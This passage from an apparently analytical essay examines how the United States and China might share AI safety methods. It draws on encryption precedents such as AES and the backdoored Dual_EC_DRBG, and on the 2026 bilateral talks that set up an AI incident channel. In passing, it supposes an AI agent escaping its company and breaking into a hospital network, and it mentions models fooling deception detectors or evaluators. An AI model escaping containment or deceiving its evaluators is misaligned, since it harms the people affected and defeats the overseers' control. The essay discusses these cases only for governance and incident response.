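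A sender can also respond to the recipient's plans without describing its own, as American scientists did when they gave France negative guidance. Suppose a Chinese company planned to train a model against its only deception detector. An American developer could warn that the model might learn to fool the detector, without describing how its own detectors work. The Chinese company would have to disclose less than France did in the nuclear case, because Chinese AI companies already publish a good deal about their training methods and the American developer could comment on a published paper.

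The drawback is that silence also conveys information. If an expert developer is known to object to every dangerous plan, a company whose plan draws no objection learns that the developer saw no danger in it. The developer could limit how much this helps the company improve capability by commenting only on safety mistakes and never on whether a plan would produce a better model.

In a secure testing environment, one side supplies the model, the other supplies the tasks, and both see only the score. If the model's owner can request scores many times, it can still tune the model to the test, so the two sides would need to agree on a limit. Cryptographers have also applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI models. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might use one to show that the model it runs is the one that passed a test, without revealing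 the weights. These methods are still at an early stage.

A trusted person can partly substitute for a secure environment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that each AI company have an independent evaluator inside it with continuing access to training, and that checkpoints apply once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* compares this proposal with Chinese practice in an interview with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology. Zhao says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role while a company develops a model.

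As Zhao describes it, Amodei's proposal concerns outside oversight of a company's own models, not sharing safety methods with rivals. Still, if both countries had such evaluators, they could discuss how to test for a danger without the companies having to talk to each other. But each evaluator would know many of its host's secrets, so both governments would probably restrict those conversations tightly.

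Waiting best protects the sender's secrets, but accidents can happen in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing an entangled method would spare the sender 60 units of harm a year, and that the recipient would otherwise discover the method in three years. Sharing it now would spare the sender 180 units. If the recipient's added capability did the sender 75 units of harm, the sender's net gain would be 105. After a year's delay, sharing could prevent only 120 units, so waiting would be better only if the harm from the added capability had fallen below 15.

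Some topics that sound sensitive are already common knowledge. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is official guidance and not binding law, lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments as risks, according to Zhao. American companies worry about the same risks, so the two countries could write a protocol about them without either revealing that the risks exist. Bucknall and colleagues favour protocols largely because protocols mostly put into writing what all parties already know.

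These techniques let a sender share something about a method even when the method as a whole is entangled with capability. They don't fully refute the premise that senders share only what is separable, because the rival usually receives a principle, a warning or a score, which may be separable even when the method behind it isn't. Encryption is stronger evidence against the premise, because the United States gave away a complete technology that was also useful to its rivals.

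### The precedent of encryption standards

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects a bank's customers from thieves, but strong encryption is also a capability, because a state can use it to hide its plans from foreign spies. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for decades and relaxed most of the restrictions only in 2000.

In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invited cryptographers from any country to propose a cipher as the new standard. It accepted fifteen candidates, and experts around the world tried to break them and published what they found. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Anyone, including America's rivals, can read the whole design and use it. In 2003 the US government approved it for protecting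 its own classified information.

The United States therefore shared a safety technology even though it failed the performance test, because the country got something valuable in return. American companies could use the same cipher as their foreign customers, and some of the world's best cryptographers had tried and failed to break it. This is good evidence against the "only if" in the premise, although NIST was setting a standard for everyone rather than helping a particular enemy.

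AES was also unusually suitable for publication. Its security depends on keeping the key secret, not the design, so its users lose nothing when a rival studies how it works. Some AI safety methods have an equivalent of the key. Google DeepMind could publish its text watermark because each user keeps a secret key, and a government can publish the format of an evaluation but keep the tasks secret. RLHF has no equivalent, because a rival would want the procedure and the know-how, and a developer that publishes those has little left to hold back.

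Another encryption standard is a warning to recipients. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers, called Dual_EC_DRBG, that used two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. It is easy to multiply such a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards and find the number. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*, outputs *sQ*, and uses *sP* to produce its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *eQ* and kept the number *e*. That person could take any output and calculate

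*e* × *sQ* = *s* × *eQ* = *sP*

and so predict everything the generator produced afterwards. Nobody else could do this or prove that *e* existed in anyone's files.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possibility in 2007. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on leaked documents, that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST withdrew the method the following year. Outsiders had found the problem quickly because of the openness, but the method stayed in the standard for about seven years after they began writing about it.

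A state that received a safety classifier from a rival would be worse off than the users of that generator, because a weakness could be hidden anywhere among the billions of numbers in the classifier's weights. As with nuclear locks, it is safer to accept a description of the method than the finished product. Bucknall and colleagues see international encryption standards as a precedent for sharing this way, since countries developed the standards together but kept their own secure implementations. They also warn that states and companies sometimes use standards to favour themselves, but think Chinese participants rarely do.

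### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries also alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks left out controls on chip exports.

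Both leaders accepted the idea when Xi visited Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither announcement mentions sharing a safety method.

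Bucknall and colleagues record an official AI dialogue between the U.S. and China in Geneva in May 2024, with plans for more. The 2026 talks, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the countries' first AI dialogue, therefore partly restarted what the two governments had begun under the previous American president. Ding's study of nuclear cooperation suggests that experts have to build trust over years before states can share complex methods. If so, a dialogue that starts again with each administration will make little progress.

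According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Neither government wants terrorists to have such capabilities, so cooperation on these topics would require less trust than cooperation on each other's military systems. In his November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected the exchange of best practices to cover testing and ways of keeping humans in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

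Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology at the summit. The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". The two statements are compatible if he objects to global rules but not bilateral ones. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that the administration gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

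Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is broader than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A pledge of this kind resembles a protocol that the two sides have yet to write down, and it transfers no technology.

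Throughout these talks, the American government insisted on keeping its technological lead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share that lead with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

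Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which quotes him, appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper with reasons to portray American cooperation as self-interested. But his description fits what American officials have said, and a state could pursue both aims if it shared only methods that conveyed little capability.

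The agreements so far fit the premise that senders share only what is separable, but they don't show that separability is the reason. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He says China is near enough to the leader to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If he is right, the two governments might refuse to exchange even a perfectly separable method.

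### Incident reports and safety methods

The incident channel, the most concrete result of the talks, is for sharing warnings, not safety technology. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and got into the network of an American hospital. Beijing could use the channel to tell American officials that the agent was there, which accounts it was using and how to cut it off. It could also tell them that the Chinese government had not ordered an attack. American engineers could then contain the agent sooner, and American leaders would be less likely to retaliate.

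In the rule for sharing, such a warning lowers *H*, the harm from one accident. It doesn't change *p*, the chance that the next Chinese agent will escape, which a better training method or monitor would lower. The two kinds of help can complement each other, but a country that received only warnings would still depend on the other side's ability to make its own systems safe.

Even a warning can reveal what the escaped agent could do or which safeguard failed. A fuller report that explained why the safeguard failed and how the company fixed it would begin to share a safety method, but it would also expose more of the company's design. The two governments therefore have to decide how much each report should contain. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

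Triolo also said that each country would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, so that its government would know about them and could share them. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. These thresholds would produce very different numbers of reports. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries develop a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for what to report and to whom. The two sides could discuss these early in the dialogue, because doing so requires no knowledge of anyone's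 models.

As of late November 2026, neither government had announced an agreement to transfer a safety method to the other. The closest thing to one was Bessent's hope that the two would exchange best practices for testing in future talks. The experts VOA interviewed thought a mechanism for reporting incidents was possible but did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation.

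Safety methods nevertheless already pass between the two countries without any agreement, because companies and researchers publish them. A Chinese developer can download Britain's Inspect framework, OpenAI's open-weight safety classifiers and Anthropic's code for the Jacobian lens. The United States shared information about its first nuclear locks with the Soviet Union in much the same way, by describing them publicly. But more complex methods require joint work, which publication can't replace, and companies don't publish what they consider too valuable or too dangerous to release. A government agreement would add most in these cases, which are also where safety methods are hardest to separate from capability.
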